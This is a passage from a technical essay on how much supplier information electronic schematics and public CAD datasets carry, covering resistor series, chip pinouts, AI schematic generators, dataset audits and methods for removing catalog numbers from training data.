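| 11 | 8.25 | 8.3 | **8.2** |

Five values in the standard differ from the rounded results, apparently because radio makers were already using them when the first edition came out in 1952. Multiplying by powers of ten gives the rest of the range, so 4.7 also stands for 47 Ω, 470 Ω and 4.7 kΩ.

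The number twelve comes from tolerance. A resistor sold as 100 Ω with a tolerance of 10% may measure anything from 90 to 110 Ω, and the next one up, 120 Ω, covers 108 to 132. If t is the tolerance and r the ratio between neighbours, the ranges meet when

r ≤ (1 + t)/(1 − t).

For 10% the limit is 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.222. Twelve steps give a ratio of 1.212, which is just small enough, while eleven would give 1.233 and leave gaps. The same calculation gives six values for a tolerance of 20% and 24 for 5%, and these are the E6 and E24 series. A factory with poor control over its process could therefore measure each resistor, label it with the nearest value and sell nearly everything it made. (Rounding to two digits opens a few small gaps, such as the one between 132 and 135 Ω.)

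Like the 24 mm thread, the 4.7 is a convention that an AI has to learn from human designs or the standard, and it doesn't identify any firm.

### What the pins give away

To order a 4.7 kΩ resistor, a buyer needs the value, the tolerance and the package, such as the common 0805, which is about 0.08 inches long and 0.05 inches wide. If 64 firms make such resistors, this description gives 0 bits of information about which firm made the part, as with the code for an M5 screw. A tight tolerance, such as 0.1%, would exclude some firms. The parts list may also give a catalog number like RC0805FR-074K7L, which belongs to the Taiwanese maker Yageo. That number gives the full 6 bits because it identifies one of the 64 firms, although the circuit works the same without it.

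The microcontroller is different because the schematic has to show what connects to each of its 48 pins. On this chip, power goes to pins 24, 36 and 48, ground to pins 23, 35 and 47, and the reset signal to pin 7. STMicroelectronics chose that arrangement, and another company's 48-pin microcontroller will usually have a different one. Someone who erased "STM32F103C8T6" from the drawing could probably recover it from the wiring. Suppose that every maker used three pairs of neighbouring pins, with ground first and power second. There would still be

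C(45, 3) = 14,190

ways to place the three pairs along a row of 48 pins. Real makers don't choose at random, but few unrelated chips would agree on all three.

The supplier also determines which voltages the chip accepts and how software controls it. A program turns on the warning light by writing to a register, a numbered location in the chip's memory, and each maker has its own map of registers. The British company Arm licenses the design of the STM32F103's processor core to many chipmakers, so they can share compilers, but chips with the same core can still have different pins and registers.

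The wiring in a working schematic for this board is therefore a good clue to who made the microcontroller, even if nobody labels the chip. It doesn't help identify who made a resistor, because a resistor's two ends are interchangeable.

### Getting chip data to a model

The differences between chips are a practical problem for using AI to draw schematics. Research on AI agents for electronic design has grown quickly, and *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts 115 such systems up to August 2026. Three from that year turn plain-language requests into circuit-board schematics. In all three, a language model writes code that becomes a drawing in KiCad, a free design program, but the systems differ in how the model gets its knowledge of real chips.

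In *PCBSchemaGen* (first released in February 2026), Zou, Han and colleagues point out that packages and pin constraints differ across vendors. They argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of circuits therefore can't adapt from one chip to another. Their system uses a language model without retraining it and supplies a knowledge graph built from the makers' datasheets. Software extracts a chip's pin table, and a language model assigns each pin one of 32 roles, such as supply, ground or logic input. The model then fills in rules from four templates, one of which forbids connecting a chip's supply pin to its ground pin. Each chip's entry is about 300 tokens long. People corrected the entries because the automatic labels had some mistakes.

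The model receives a description of the circuit, its inputs and outputs, and the components it must use. A conventional program checks the result and reports errors at the level of individual pins, and the model gets up to three chances to repair them. Zou and colleagues tested this method on 62 tasks they wrote and 165 based on open-source schematics. Together, the tasks involve hundreds of real chips. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0% of its attempts on the first set and 79.3% on the second. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, passed 81.3% and 69.8%.

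Removing the knowledge graph reduced Gemma's score on the first set from 81.3% to 26.8%, and on the hard tasks from 47.1% to 2.0%. So the model had learned a good deal about circuits in general but not enough about particular chips. This is encouraging for a design-only AI, because the missing information fits in a short table of pins with no prices, stock levels or addresses. Developers could perhaps replace the chips' names with arbitrary labels and keep most of the benefit. Zou and colleagues didn't try this, and a model trained on many datasheets might identify a chip from its pins anyway.

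In *SchGen* (May 2026), Luo, Zhang and colleagues took the approach that Zou and colleagues had argued against. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model, also called SchGen, on 2,105 schematics. The designs came from datasheets and from SparkFun, an American company that sells electronics to hobbyists. Most open designs exist online only as pictures, so a larger model converted them to code and people fixed the mistakes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues criticize the first version of PCBSchemaGen for testing only 23 tasks, although the April results for PCBSchemaGen cover the 227 above.

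On a test set of 500 samples from the same collection, 82% of SchGen's circuits ran without critical errors, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2 using the same drawing commands. Experts judged that 60.5% of a sample of 100 SchGen circuits would work, compared with 50% for GPT-5.2. But the 2,105 schematics include only 1,390 unique designs, so a random test set probably overlaps with the training data. On 988 samples from GitHub projects, only 66% of SchGen's circuits were valid, compared with 77% of GPT-5.2's, and the two matched the original connections about equally well. These results give some support to Zou and colleagues' argument, but SchGen still scored 66%, so a fine-tuned model can transfer part of what it learned.

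SchGen's training data also contain more supplier information than a pin table does. One sample circuit has a resistor labeled only "R", with the value 220, next to an AP2112K-1.8 regulator from Diodes Incorporated. A model trained on many such circuits learns which chips SparkFun's engineers prefer and what they use them for.

*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, June 2026) gives a language model tools for looking up parts. One tool searches the KiCad library on the user's computer and returns exact part names, pins and footprints (the patterns of copper pads that parts sit on). Another finds a chip's datasheet and summarizes how to wire the chip. The researchers tested four models on 20 tasks, with five attempts at each, and counted an attempt as a success only if it matched a reference circuit. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of its attempts overall and 72% of those on the hard tasks,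 and it solved every task at least once.

### Wrong parts and invented ones

A language model that writes a schematic from memory can produce a plausible part number that doesn't exist, or give a real chip a pin it doesn't have. These systems catch most of these errors by running the code. If pcbGPT's model uses a part that isn't in the library, the program rejects the circuit. If it uses a pin that doesn't exist, the error message lists the real ones. When the datasheet tool fails, it reports the component as unavailable so that the model can use a different one. SchGen's code also stops at a nonexistent pin name.

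None of the three papers reports invented part numbers separately from other mistakes. The closest figure is from SchGen's expert review, which found 0.06 wrong or missing components per circuit, compared with 0.11 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for SchGen's base model before fine-tuning. For PCBSchemaGen, 16% to 18% of the failures on the open-source tasks happened before the electrical checks began. Any invented part names would presumably be among these, along with ordinary programming errors.

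Choosing the wrong ordinary part seems to be a bigger problem. A human grader found that 115 of pcbGPT's 400 circuits would not work. In 59% of these, a supporting component such as a resistor or capacitor was missing, unnecessary or the wrong kind, and in 34% such a component had the wrong value. So many of the errors involved the parts with the least supplier information.

A library check also can't establish that a part is on sale. For resistors, KiCad's library has a single generic symbol that accepts any value, and one of King and colleagues' own tasks specifies a resistor of 17 kΩ. Together with one of 33 kΩ, it reduces 5 volts to exactly

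5 × 33/(17 + 33) = 3.3 volts.

But 17 isn't in E24, where the neighbouring values are 16 and 18. An engineer would probably use 18 kΩ and accept 3.24 volts. To avoid values outside the series, Zou and colleagues tell the model to prefer E24 values, giving 4.7k as a good example and 6k as a bad one. A model can therefore get the whole convention from one line in a prompt, without learning it from drawings.

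Some of the tests reward choosing a particular supplier. Another of King and colleagues' tasks asks for an I²C memory for a 3.3-volt microcontroller but names no supplier. The reference circuit contains Microchip's 24LC256 and an Arduino Nano ESP32 board, and the scoring program doesn't accept substitutes. All four models matched the reference circuit in all five attempts. King and colleagues describe no instruction telling the models which memory to use, so the models may have had the same default, or the search tool may have listed that chip first.

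The choice of test tasks can also favor a supplier. Three of the five hard tasks require a sensor from Bosch Sensortec, where one of the paper's authors works. The chips are popular, so this may be a coincidence, but people who write examples for an AI naturally use parts they know.

### Second sources on the greenhouse board

Chips don't always tie a design to one firm. Buyers have long asked for a second source, meaning another company that makes an interchangeable chip. In 1982 Intel licensed its rival AMD to make Intel processors because IBM wanted two suppliers for the chip in its personal computer. Standard interfaces such as I²C and USB also reduce dependence on one firm, since chips from different firms can share the same wires. One could therefore object that single-source chips are a smaller problem than the 48 pins suggest.

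The objection is right for two of the four chips on the greenhouse board. Many firms make regulators in the 1117 family with the same three connections. King and colleagues use the AMS1117-3.3, while Zou and colleagues' library has the TLV1117-33 from Texas Instruments. The buyer only has to check details such as which output capacitor the regulator needs. STMicroelectronics and onsemi sell memories that fit the same eight pads as Microchip's 24LC256 and respond to the same basic commands.

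Other companies sell imitations of the microcontroller. One is the GD32F103C8T6, from the Chinese company GigaDevice, which has the same pin layout and largely compatible registers. Its timing differs in places, so a program that relies on exact delays may need changes. The designer could allow either chip, but only after testing the software on both.

The sensor has no interchangeable replacement from another maker. I²C standardizes how data travels along the wires, but Bosch decided which register contains the temperature and how to convert the raw reading into degrees. A rival's sensor can take the same measurements and use the same two wires but still need different software and a different pattern of pads.

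Suppose there are 64 possible makers for each kind of part. The table shows how many of them could supply something that works on the board. These counts are invented but plausible.

| Part | Makers that could supply it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 kΩ resistor, 0805 | 64 | 0 |
| 1117 regulator, 3.3 V | 16 | 2 |
| 24-series memory | 8 | 3 |
| STM32F103 or compatible | 4 | 4 |
| BME280 | 1 | 6 |

Without second sources, each of the four chips would carry 6 bits of supplier information, for a total of 24. Second sourcing reduces the total to 15 bits, a drop of slightly more than a third, and the sensor accounts for much of what remains.

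The four catalog numbers on the drawing, like SKF's seal suffix, are evidence about the firms that assigned them, even if other firms supply the parts. The designer could reduce this evidence by writing "3.3 V regulator, 1117 pinout" and "256-kilobit I²C memory, 24-series pinout" instead, and the schematic would still be complete.

"A sensor for temperature, humidity and pressure with an I²C connection" is also a reasonable functional specification, but nobody can draw the sensor's pins, choose its pads or write its software until someone picks a product. A design-only AI that didn't know any sensor products would have to leave a gap in the schematic or ask the implementer for a datasheet.

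## Supplier content in public CAD datasets

An AI that learns engineering from other people's designs will learn about suppliers only if those designs contain traces of them. Few companies publish their drawings, and *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (Regenwetter, Heyrani Nobari and Ahmed, 2021) lists the shortage of large public datasets among the field's main problems. Researchers therefore share a small number of CAD datasets, collections of computer-aided design files used to train or test models. Some of the files come from hobbyists and students, some from sellers' catalogs, and some from programs that generate parts from published standards. How much a dataset reveals about suppliers depends mostly on which of these sources it uses and what its builders kept.

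### A million files from Onshape

The largest collection is ABC. Koch, Williams and colleagues (2018) spent four months gathering over a million models that Onshape users had made public. Onshape doesn't curate these models, so they range from working machines to simple cubes made by beginners. Koch and colleagues wrote filters to remove empty files, defective models and models consisting of a single box or cylinder.

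ABC stores exact surfaces and curves. It represents a hole as a cylinder with a radius, so a 5 mm hole keeps its size, and it also preserves the unusual hole spacing of a particular maker's hinge. The metadata list each model's creator and copyright owner, an Onshape user who may have no connection with the company that makes the part. ABC has no category labels, so Koch and colleagues give no figure for the share of standard parts.

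Many later models train on DeepCAD instead. *GenCAD* (2024) explains that researchers made this dataset in 2021 by cleaning ABC and retrieving each part's design history from Onshape. DeepCAD records about 178,000 parts as sequences of steps, such as drawing a circle and pulling it into a cylinder. These sequences have no place for a part name. DeepCAD also scales every part to fit the same cube and rounds each dimension to one of 256 levels. For a bracket 100 mm long, one level is about 0.4 mm, so a 5 mm hole and a 5.3 mm hole can end up the same. A model trained on DeepCAD alone would miss both the suppliers and most of the size conventions.

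### The names people give their parts

In *What's in a Name?*, Meltzer, Lambourne and Grandi (2023) made the closest study of the text in ABC. They extracted the names that users had given to parts, modeling features and documents, excluding duplicate documents and the names that Onshape assigns automatically. This left 950,335 part names. Only 80,282 of ABC's 456,811 documents had any usable part or feature names, and users had named only 47% of the solid objects across the whole dataset.

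Meltzer and colleagues used the fastener library of Autodesk Inventor, another CAD program, to search for part names that contained both a standard and a valid size, such as "ISO 4762 M6x16". They found 5,008 fasteners in 471 documents, about 0.5% of the part names, but the search would miss less specific names such as "M5 washer". When they sorted 250 random names by hand, seven (2.8%) were fasteners. With so few, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Neither method counts screws that designers left unnamed.

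Some of the part names are wrong. Several parts in one document are named "Slotted head cap screw ISO 4762", although ISO 4762 screws have a hexagonal socket instead of a slot. An AI that learned from this document would associate ISO 4762 with slotted screws.

Meltzer and colleagues mainly tested whether a language model could interpret such names. They used DistilBERT, a small model trained on Wikipedia and books, to judge whether two parts came from the same document, to pick a missing part from 512 candidates, and to pick a document's name from 512 candidates. They also fine-tuned a copy on the names in ABC. For comparison, they tested TechNet, a set of word representations built from patents, and FastText, a simpler method trained only on ABC's names.

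| Accuracy (%) | Same document | Missing part | Document name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| TechNet | 61.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| FastText | 66.6 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| DistilBERT | 68.0 | 27.2 | 18.0 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 68.9 | 32.1 | 19.3 |

Fine-tuning helped most with missing parts. Meltzer and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned technical vocabulary, brand names and part numbers from the names, but they didn't measure how much each contributed.

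The examples show that a model can use a part code without identifying its supplier. Given "20.1125 30 r 90" and "20.1136 30 r 60", both FastText and the fine-tuned DistilBERT correctly chose "20.1134 30 r 30" as the missing part. Matching similar strings would be enough for that. In a harder case, only DistilBERT correctly matched a "bearing spacer" with an "m5 washer", an "f695" and a "nema17". F695 designates a small flanged bearing and NEMA 17 is a standard motor size, so the match relied on standard designations rather than supplier information.

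These results are now mostly of historical interest, because DistilBERT is tiny by current standards and had probably seen very few parts catalogs.

### A catalog number that looked like noise

Besides the fasteners, 15.6% of the names in the hand-sorted sample could be either part codes or somebody's own naming system, and another 1.6% could be either part codes or materials. The share of names that point to a seller could therefore be anywhere from almost none to about one in six, depending on how many of these are catalog numbers.

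One document in the study has seven parts with names like 47065t604 and 47065t217. Meltzer and colleagues searched the internet for 47065t604, found no sign that it was a common part code, and left the question open. But the names consist of five digits, a letter and three digits, like McMaster-Carr's screw number 91292A200. McMaster-Carr also uses the letter T in part numbers. In *McMastercarr 45mm T-slot*, josh B. shared a model of McMaster-Carr part 5537T103, an aluminum rail with grooves that hold bolts, used to build machine frames and workbenches.

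The seven codes are therefore probably McMaster-Carr's, and the shared 47065 suggests a family of related products. In 2019, visitors to McMaster-Carr's *T-Slotted Framing* page could click on a part number to get a 3-D model. An engineer could have downloaded a model and imported it into Onshape without renaming it, which would have kept the part number.

Three specialists with a search engine could not identify what was probably a very large distributor's catalog number, because they had no table to decode it. An AI that had read the distributor's catalog might recognize all seven at once, so the supplier information an AI can get from a dataset depends partly on what else it has read.

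### Assemblies and links to the originals

Catalog parts are most useful inside larger machines, so collections of assemblies probably contain more of them. For *AutoMate* (2021), Benjamin Jones and colleagues scraped assemblies from public Onshape documents and removed duplicates. They wanted to predict mates, Onshape's word for the constraints that hold two parts together. The collection has 92,529 assemblies and 541,635 mates, according to the survey *Geometric Deep Learning for Computer-Aided Design* (2024).

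*AutoMate* (Jones, 2023) released about 35 gigabytes of CAD data online. The data includes the shape of every part in two formats, a description of each assembly, and tables of metadata about parts, assemblies and mates. The network that Jones and colleagues trained on it suggests how to complete a mate with 72.2% accuracy, using the shapes of parts and no part names.

The release also includes Python code for looking up the Onshape document that each item came from. This is good practice because it lets other researchers check the data against the originals. But those documents may contain the part names, the designer's notes and a vendor field. Removing every name from AutoMate's own files wouldn't stop a person or AI agent with a network connection from finding this information. An AI that trains offline, as in davidad's sandbox, couldn't follow the links. Some links will also have stopped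 working as users deleted or changed their documents.

The Fusion 360 Gallery is a similar collection from Autodesk, built from designs that Fusion users shared online. *JoinABLe* (Willis, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2021) released its assembly dataset, which has 8,251 assemblies with about 154,000 parts. The dataset records joints (Fusion's counterpart to mates), the surfaces where parts touch, and holes. A separate set covers 32,148 joints between 23,029 parts. The paper's network, which like AutoMate's needs only the parts' shapes, found the right joint 79.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

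*Error Notebook-Guided, Training-Free Part Retrieval in 3D CAD Assemblies via Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and Tan, 2025) uses 752 of these assemblies, which have between 2 and 249 parts each and come with pictures, STEP files and other metadata. The researchers wanted a model to find parts that match a written specification, so they used GPT-4o to write a short description of each part's shape from the pictures. The search model therefore receives something like "flat plate with four holes" where the designer may have typed a catalog number.

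Some of the 154,000 parts probably came from McMaster-Carr through Fusion's menu, with their catalog numbers attached. Nobody seems to have counted these parts, or the standard parts in either collection.

### Models from sellers' catalogs

Other datasets come partly or wholly from sellers. Kim, Chi and colleagues published the Mechanical Components Benchmark in 2020, with 58,696 models in 68 classes such as screws, nuts, bearings and gears. The models came from TraceParts, from GrabCAD, where engineers share their work, and from 3D Warehouse, the site where josh B. posted the aluminum rail. Almost everything in the dataset is a type of part you can buy, but not necessarily a standard part, because many gears and hinges follow no dimensional standard.

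The benchmark stores each model as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, with a label for its class. Josh B.'s page lists the rail's catalog number, alloy, country of origin (the United States) and export classification. A mesh of the rail keeps its shape but none of these details. The class label gives no information about the supplier, because a screw gets the same label whoever made it.

Researchers who train classifiers often also scale all the models to the same size, which removes more information. After scaling, an M5 cap screw is hard to tell from an M6, because the head is 1.70 times as wide as the thread on an M5 (8.5/5) and 1.67 times as wide on an M6 (10/6). This benchmark probably has a higher proportion of suppliers' own models than ABC, but much less text that would identify them.

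Seller influence can also be harmless. In 2019, Bharadwaj, Xu and colleagues described FabWave in *Development of a Pilot Manufacturing Cyberinfrastructure*. The collection contains parts by students at two American universities and 4,700 assemblies from GrabCAD and Autodesk's gallery. They sorted the students' parts into categories taken from McMaster-Carr's website, which doesn't connect the parts themselves to McMaster-Carr. For the downloaded assemblies, though, they saved the author's name and the web address, so these can be traced to the originals, as in AutoMate.

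A small set of TraceParts models contains a surprising supplier trace. *CAD 3D Model classification by Graph Neural Networks* (Mandelli and Berretti, 2022) uses 100 STEP files downloaded for each of six classes: screws, nuts, hinges, fans, iron bars and wheels. It converts each file into a graph in which every entity, such as a point, an edge or a surface, is a node, and every reference from one entity to another is a link. Each node keeps the entity's type but not its dimensions or text.

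Companies draw the same shape in different ways. One may define a ball as a single sphere and another as two half-spheres, so the balls look identical but have different graphs. Although the 100 screws look different, each has 773 nodes because they all come from one company that draws screws in one way. The iron bars also come from one company, and each has 130 nodes. The nuts average 981 nodes but vary widely.

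Mandelli and Berretti's network classified all 60 models in its test set correctly. For screws and iron bars, it could have done this by recognizing the company's drawing style, since a program that only counted nodes would have done nearly as well. This doesn't prove that it relied on style. A network given pictures of the models also scored 100%, so the classes are easy to distinguish by eye.

The set can't show whether file structure identifies a supplier, because it has no screws from a second company. If each of 64 companies had its own recognizable way of drawing screws, a file with no names in it would still carry the full 6 bits needed to identify the company. Someone could test this by downloading the same ISO 4762 screw from many TraceParts catalogs and training a network to predict the company. Converting the files to meshes would remove much of the identifying structure, but importing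 them into another CAD program might not, since a ball made of two halves could stay that way.

### Parts generated from standards

Two newer datasets contain no files from users. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) released 17,900 short programs, each of which draws one part. Experts wrote a generator for each of 106 families of parts, including gears, springs and twist drills. The generators for 52 of these families take their dimensions from 47 published standards. The diameters of the twist drills, for example, come from the German standard DIN 338. The other 54 families cover parts without a formal standard, such as twisted brackets.

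This shows an AI conventions but few or no sellers. It also lacks the clue to availability that an AI could get by counting beams in real buildings, because BenchCAD's generators aim for a similar number of easy, medium and hard versions within each family, whatever people order. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their parts may not meet every tolerance and material requirement in the standards.

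A model can learn these conventions only if they are in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to write such programs from pictures. On ten families of parts, a version trained on other examples from those families produced shapes that overlapped the correct ones by 76% on average, compared with 46% for a version that had never seen those families. Larger models had similar trouble with details set by a standard. One recognized a coil spring but drew it with even spacing throughout, although DIN 2095 calls for flattened ends that the spring can stand on.

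MHCAD, the other new set, has no CAD files. In *GOPR-CAD*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 descriptions of standard mechanical parts based on *Machinery's Handbook*, a reference book that machinists have used for over a century. A model has to produce each part from its description, and software then checks features such as holes and their alignment. In Pang and colleagues' own system, a language model chooses from a fixed library of drawing operations and a conventional program carries them out. This system passed 82.7% of the checks, compared with 37.4% for the next best method. They didn't train the language model for this task, so any information it had about parts or suppliers came from elsewhere.

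### Training sets and test sets

Supplier content in a dataset matters most if someone trains a model on it. A test set adds no supplier information to a model unless it ends up in a later model's training data.

| Collection | Size | Main use | Likely traces of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Over 1 million models | Training and testing | Part names, exact shapes |
| DeepCAD | About 178,000 parts | Training | Almost none |
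| AutoMate | 92,529 assemblies | Training | Exact shapes, links to originals |
| Fusion 360 Gallery assemblies | 8,251 assemblies | Training and testing | Metadata, exact shapes |
| Mechanical Components Benchmark | 58,696 models | Training and testing | Shapes only |
| TraceParts set | 600 models | Training and testing | Exact shapes, drawing style |
| BenchCAD | 17,900 programs | Mostly testing | Few or none |
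| MHCAD | 300 descriptions | Testing | Few or none |

Researchers often combine these sets. The test in *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) combines 159 BenchCAD programs with 141 single parts and 150 pairs of joined parts from the Fusion 360 Gallery. *Automatic assembly modeling through attention-based assembly feature mate prediction* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new training set of 529 assemblies with 43,646 parts, because the existing sets lacked labels for the features that fit together.

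BenchCAD shows why a clean dataset doesn't guarantee a clean model. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on it, BenchCAD made up only a third of the training data. The rest came from two other collections, one of which adds written descriptions to DeepCAD, whose designs originally came from Onshape's users. The starting model had also learned from a great deal of general text and images. A developer who wanted an AI with no knowledge of suppliers would have to check all of these sources.

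### How to audit a dataset

An audit would replace these guesses with numbers. It could begin by searching the text in each file for the names of manufacturers and distributors, and then for the formats of their catalog numbers. This text includes part names, document names, descriptions and the fields of the STEP file.

| Format | Example | Probable owner | What else it might be |
|---|---|---|---|
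| Four or five digits, a letter, more digits | 91292A200 | McMaster-Carr | A company's in-house number |
| Five digits, a hyphen, three digits | 40304-075 | Schroff | A drawing number |
| CL, a hyphen, a number | CL-1-RP | Carr Lane | A designer's initials |
| Bearing code with 2RS1 or 2RSH | 6205-2RSH | SKF | A copy of SKF's suffix |
| ISO or DIN with a number | ISO 4762 | No seller | |

Every format will produce false matches, so the auditor should look up a sample of the matches in the sellers' catalogs. Checking a sample of the names that the search didn't flag is just as important. Suppose a search of ABC's 950,335 part names flags 5,000, and three-quarters of those, or 3,750, are real catalog numbers. If the auditor then reads 1,000 of the unflagged names and finds ten more catalog numbers, about 1% of the 945,000 unflagged names, or roughly 9,500, are catalog numbers that the search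 missed. The search would have found less than a third of the roughly 13,000 catalog numbers in the dataset.

The shapes need a separate search. Software would compare each part's dimensions with the models in suppliers' libraries and count the suppliers that offer a match, which gives the k in log2(N/k). It would have to allow for threads and small details that the designer removed. The auditor could measure how much the software misses by planting 100 models from known suppliers in the dataset and counting how many it identifies.

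The results should give both the share of files and the share of distinct parts with supplier content, because the two can differ enormously. Imagine a dataset with 10,000 part files. One McMaster-Carr screw accounts for 2,000 of them, and the other 8,000 are all different, with catalog numbers on 80. Then

2,080 / 10,000 ≈ 21% of the files

81 / 8,001 ≈ 1% of the distinct parts

identify a seller. The share of files indicates how often a model would meet a seller's number during training, and the share of distinct parts how much of a catalog it could learn. For collections like AutoMate and FabWave, the auditor should also report how much more turns up when someone follows the links to the originals. Distributors and manufacturers need separate counts too.

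There seems to be no published audit of this kind for any of these datasets. Meltzer and colleagues came closest, but they were looking for meaning in the names and counted sellers only by accident, if at all. They released their code and the names with their original capitalization, so someone could run the text search on ABC without reprocessing a million CAD files.

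## Removing supplier content from training data

A developer who finds catalog numbers in an audit can clean the dataset before training on it. The mildest option is to delete names and metadata. Stricter options are to also remove duplicate parts, and then to replace standard parts with envelopes, which are plain blocks or cylinders that fill the same space. The most severe option is to discard human designs and train only on randomly generated shapes, as in davidad's simulator.

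An invented assembly contains a screw labelled AB-1047, a bearing labelled 6205-2RS1 and a hinge with its maker's catalog number. Suppose 64 firms supply each kind of part and only SKF uses the suffix 2RS1. The hinge follows no standard. As in the earlier example, eight firms put the holes 37 mm apart, and two of those make the leaves 2.5 mm thick. The table gives the supplier information, in bits, that remains after each step for a reader who has every seller's catalog.

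| Cleaning step | Screw | Bearing | Hinge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Delete names and metadata | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Also remove duplicates | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Also replace standard parts with envelopes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Replace every bought part with an envelope | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Train only on random shapes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the names removes 13 of the 18 bits of supplier information. Removing duplicates and replacing standard parts then make no difference to the total, because a screw or bearing without a name carries no information about its supplier. Those steps mostly remove knowledge of conventions and availability. The hinge, which isn't a standard part, still reveals information about its supplier. Replacing it with an envelope doesn't fully solve this, because the bracket behind it still has screw holes 37 mm apart.

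### Deleting the names

A cleaning script would blank the STEP headers, part names, descriptions and vendor fields, and cut the links to the original documents. It should delete words rather than whole files. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work on text in which unwanted words often appeared in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping the documents lost good data. Similarly, a design AI should still learn from a gearbox file with twenty catalog numbers once the numbers are removed.

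But software can work out some of the deleted names from the parts' shapes. *Development of a neural network to recognize standards and features* (Neb, Briki and Schoenhof, 2020) describes a program that does this for assembly planners, who need to know which tools a machine requires. The program splits a SolidWorks assembly into its parts and converts each part into a grid of small cubes, marked 1 for material and 0 for empty space. A neural network then sorts the parts into ten classes: hexagon head screws, socket head cap screws, countersunk socket screws, hexagon nuts, retaining rings for shafts, retaining rings for bores, washers, two forms of parallel key (a small bar that locks a wheel to its shaft), and everything else.

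The researchers made the training data by rotating 1,897 models, only 11 of them washers, to produce 1.3 million examples. The best network classified 98.5% of the test examples correctly with 128 cubes along each side of the grid, and about 90% with 32. They seem to have split the data after rotating it, so the test set probably included rotated copies of parts from the training set.

The network outputs only a class. A set of rules then checks the class and measures the part. To find the key size of a socket, for example, the program looks for six flat faces of equal area and measures the distance across them. This stage uses the native SolidWorks file because the cubes are too coarse to show a thread.

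Neb and colleagues tried the program on two small assemblies. One was a version of the Cranfield benchmark, a standard exercise for assembly robots, with two screws, two nuts and two washers. The other was a gear unit with four screws, five retaining rings and two keys. The program found all 17 of these parts and returned eight different designations, including "ISO 4762 - M5x30 - 8.8". It ignored the gear unit's roller bearing and gears, which were outside its nine classes.

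The program read the "8.8" from the name of the part's configuration, where the designer had typed it, not from the shape. It took the thread details from another text-like entry in the SolidWorks file and the tightening torque from the parts list. It also labelled a nut 10.9, which is a strength class for screws; nuts have single-number classes such as 10.

Deleting the names would have kept this program from recovering the full code. Screws in class 8.8 and class 12.9 can have identical shapes, and measuring can't tell those apart. It also can't distinguish ISO 4032 nuts, which have coarse threads, from ISO 8673 nuts, which have fine threads, if the file doesn't record the thread. But "ISO 4762 M5×30" could probably still be recovered from the shape, since an 8.5 mm head and a 4 mm socket both indicate M5.

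Recognition has improved since then. Iwase (2026), in *Fastener-centric acquisition and AND/OR graph representation of state-dependent disassembly knowledge*, used a program to find the fasteners in a CAD model and so simulate taking the product apart. The program classifies each part from 12 pictures as a hex-head bolt, a socket head cap screw or a nut, then checks that it has the right features, such as an external thread. Iwase trained it only on computer-generated images. The program accepted all 13 fasteners in a purpose-built test assembly and all 36 in a robot gripper, and rejected all 24 other parts.

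No misses in 49 is a good result, but the true miss rate could still be around 6%, and two assemblies are a narrow sample. The program also appears easy to defeat because it requires threads, which an engineer might strip from a screw to make the file smaller. When the program does recognize a bolt, it estimates the shank diameter but doesn't return a standard or a strength class.

General-purpose models can now do similar work without special training. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 12 STEP files and a list of ten classes, and it put every part in the right class within four minutes. It also measured the parts, finding a 17 mm bore and a 40 mm outside diameter on a roller bearing. A bearing table shows that a bearing this size probably has a code ending in 203, as in the 6203 ball bearing. A socket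 head cap screw had a 30 mm shank and a 45 mm head, which fits an M30, although the file contained no modelled thread. The researchers didn't ask for designations, so how often GPT-6 Astra would get them right is unknown.

One of the 12 files still contained the name "Quick coupler (male)", and GPT-6 Astra cited it as evidence. The part was half of a quick-disconnect coupling for a fluid line. When the researchers withheld the list of classes and turned off web search, GPT-6 Astra called the part a check valve. They didn't repeat the test with the name deleted, so it isn't clear how much the name helped. Still, the case shows that a model can use a name that a cleaning script misses.

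### A designation is not a seller

None of these three studies tested whether a seller could be identified. Correctly restoring the name "ISO 4762 M5×30" to an unnamed screw does not reveal who made it, so deleting names removes more supplier knowledge than the recognition results suggest.

The quick coupling is a harder case because makers often use their own shapes. With web search on and no list of classes, GPT-6 Astra described it as a male coupling for water lines whose interface standard could not be determined without the other half. Someone with the makers' CAD libraries might do better by comparing dimensions, as with the hinge.

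Even identifying a part's standard designation from its dimensions requires a table that links the two. *FORGE* (Jian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from the GPT-5.2 generation on tasks such as spotting a part of the wrong size in a batch, using parts that included M10 to M20 nuts. It concluded that lack of specialist knowledge limited the models more than trouble locating parts in the pictures. A model trained only on designs without part names might learn that 8.5 mm heads go with 4 mm sockets without ever connecting them to ISO 4762, but a model also trained on web text already has the table that links them.

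### One copy of each part

Developers of language models remove duplicates for a different reason. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting duplicate and near-duplicate passages before training so that the model memorizes less of its data. Doing the same with CAD files would make a model less likely to memorize a catalog number that appears in thousands of designs.

Filtering can remove most of a collection. Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026), in *CADENA*, built a test set called CADENA-Bench from about 60,000 parts in three collections, including the Mechanical Components Benchmark, and kept 3,396, or about 6%. Software grouped parts with similar shapes, then people inspected roughly 300 groups and kept one example of each duplicated part, counting mirrored and slightly resized parts as duplicates. They also removed assemblies, plain blocks and other shapes too simple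 to be a useful test. Duplicates therefore account for only some of the roughly 56,600 removals, and the paper gives no separate count for each exclusion.

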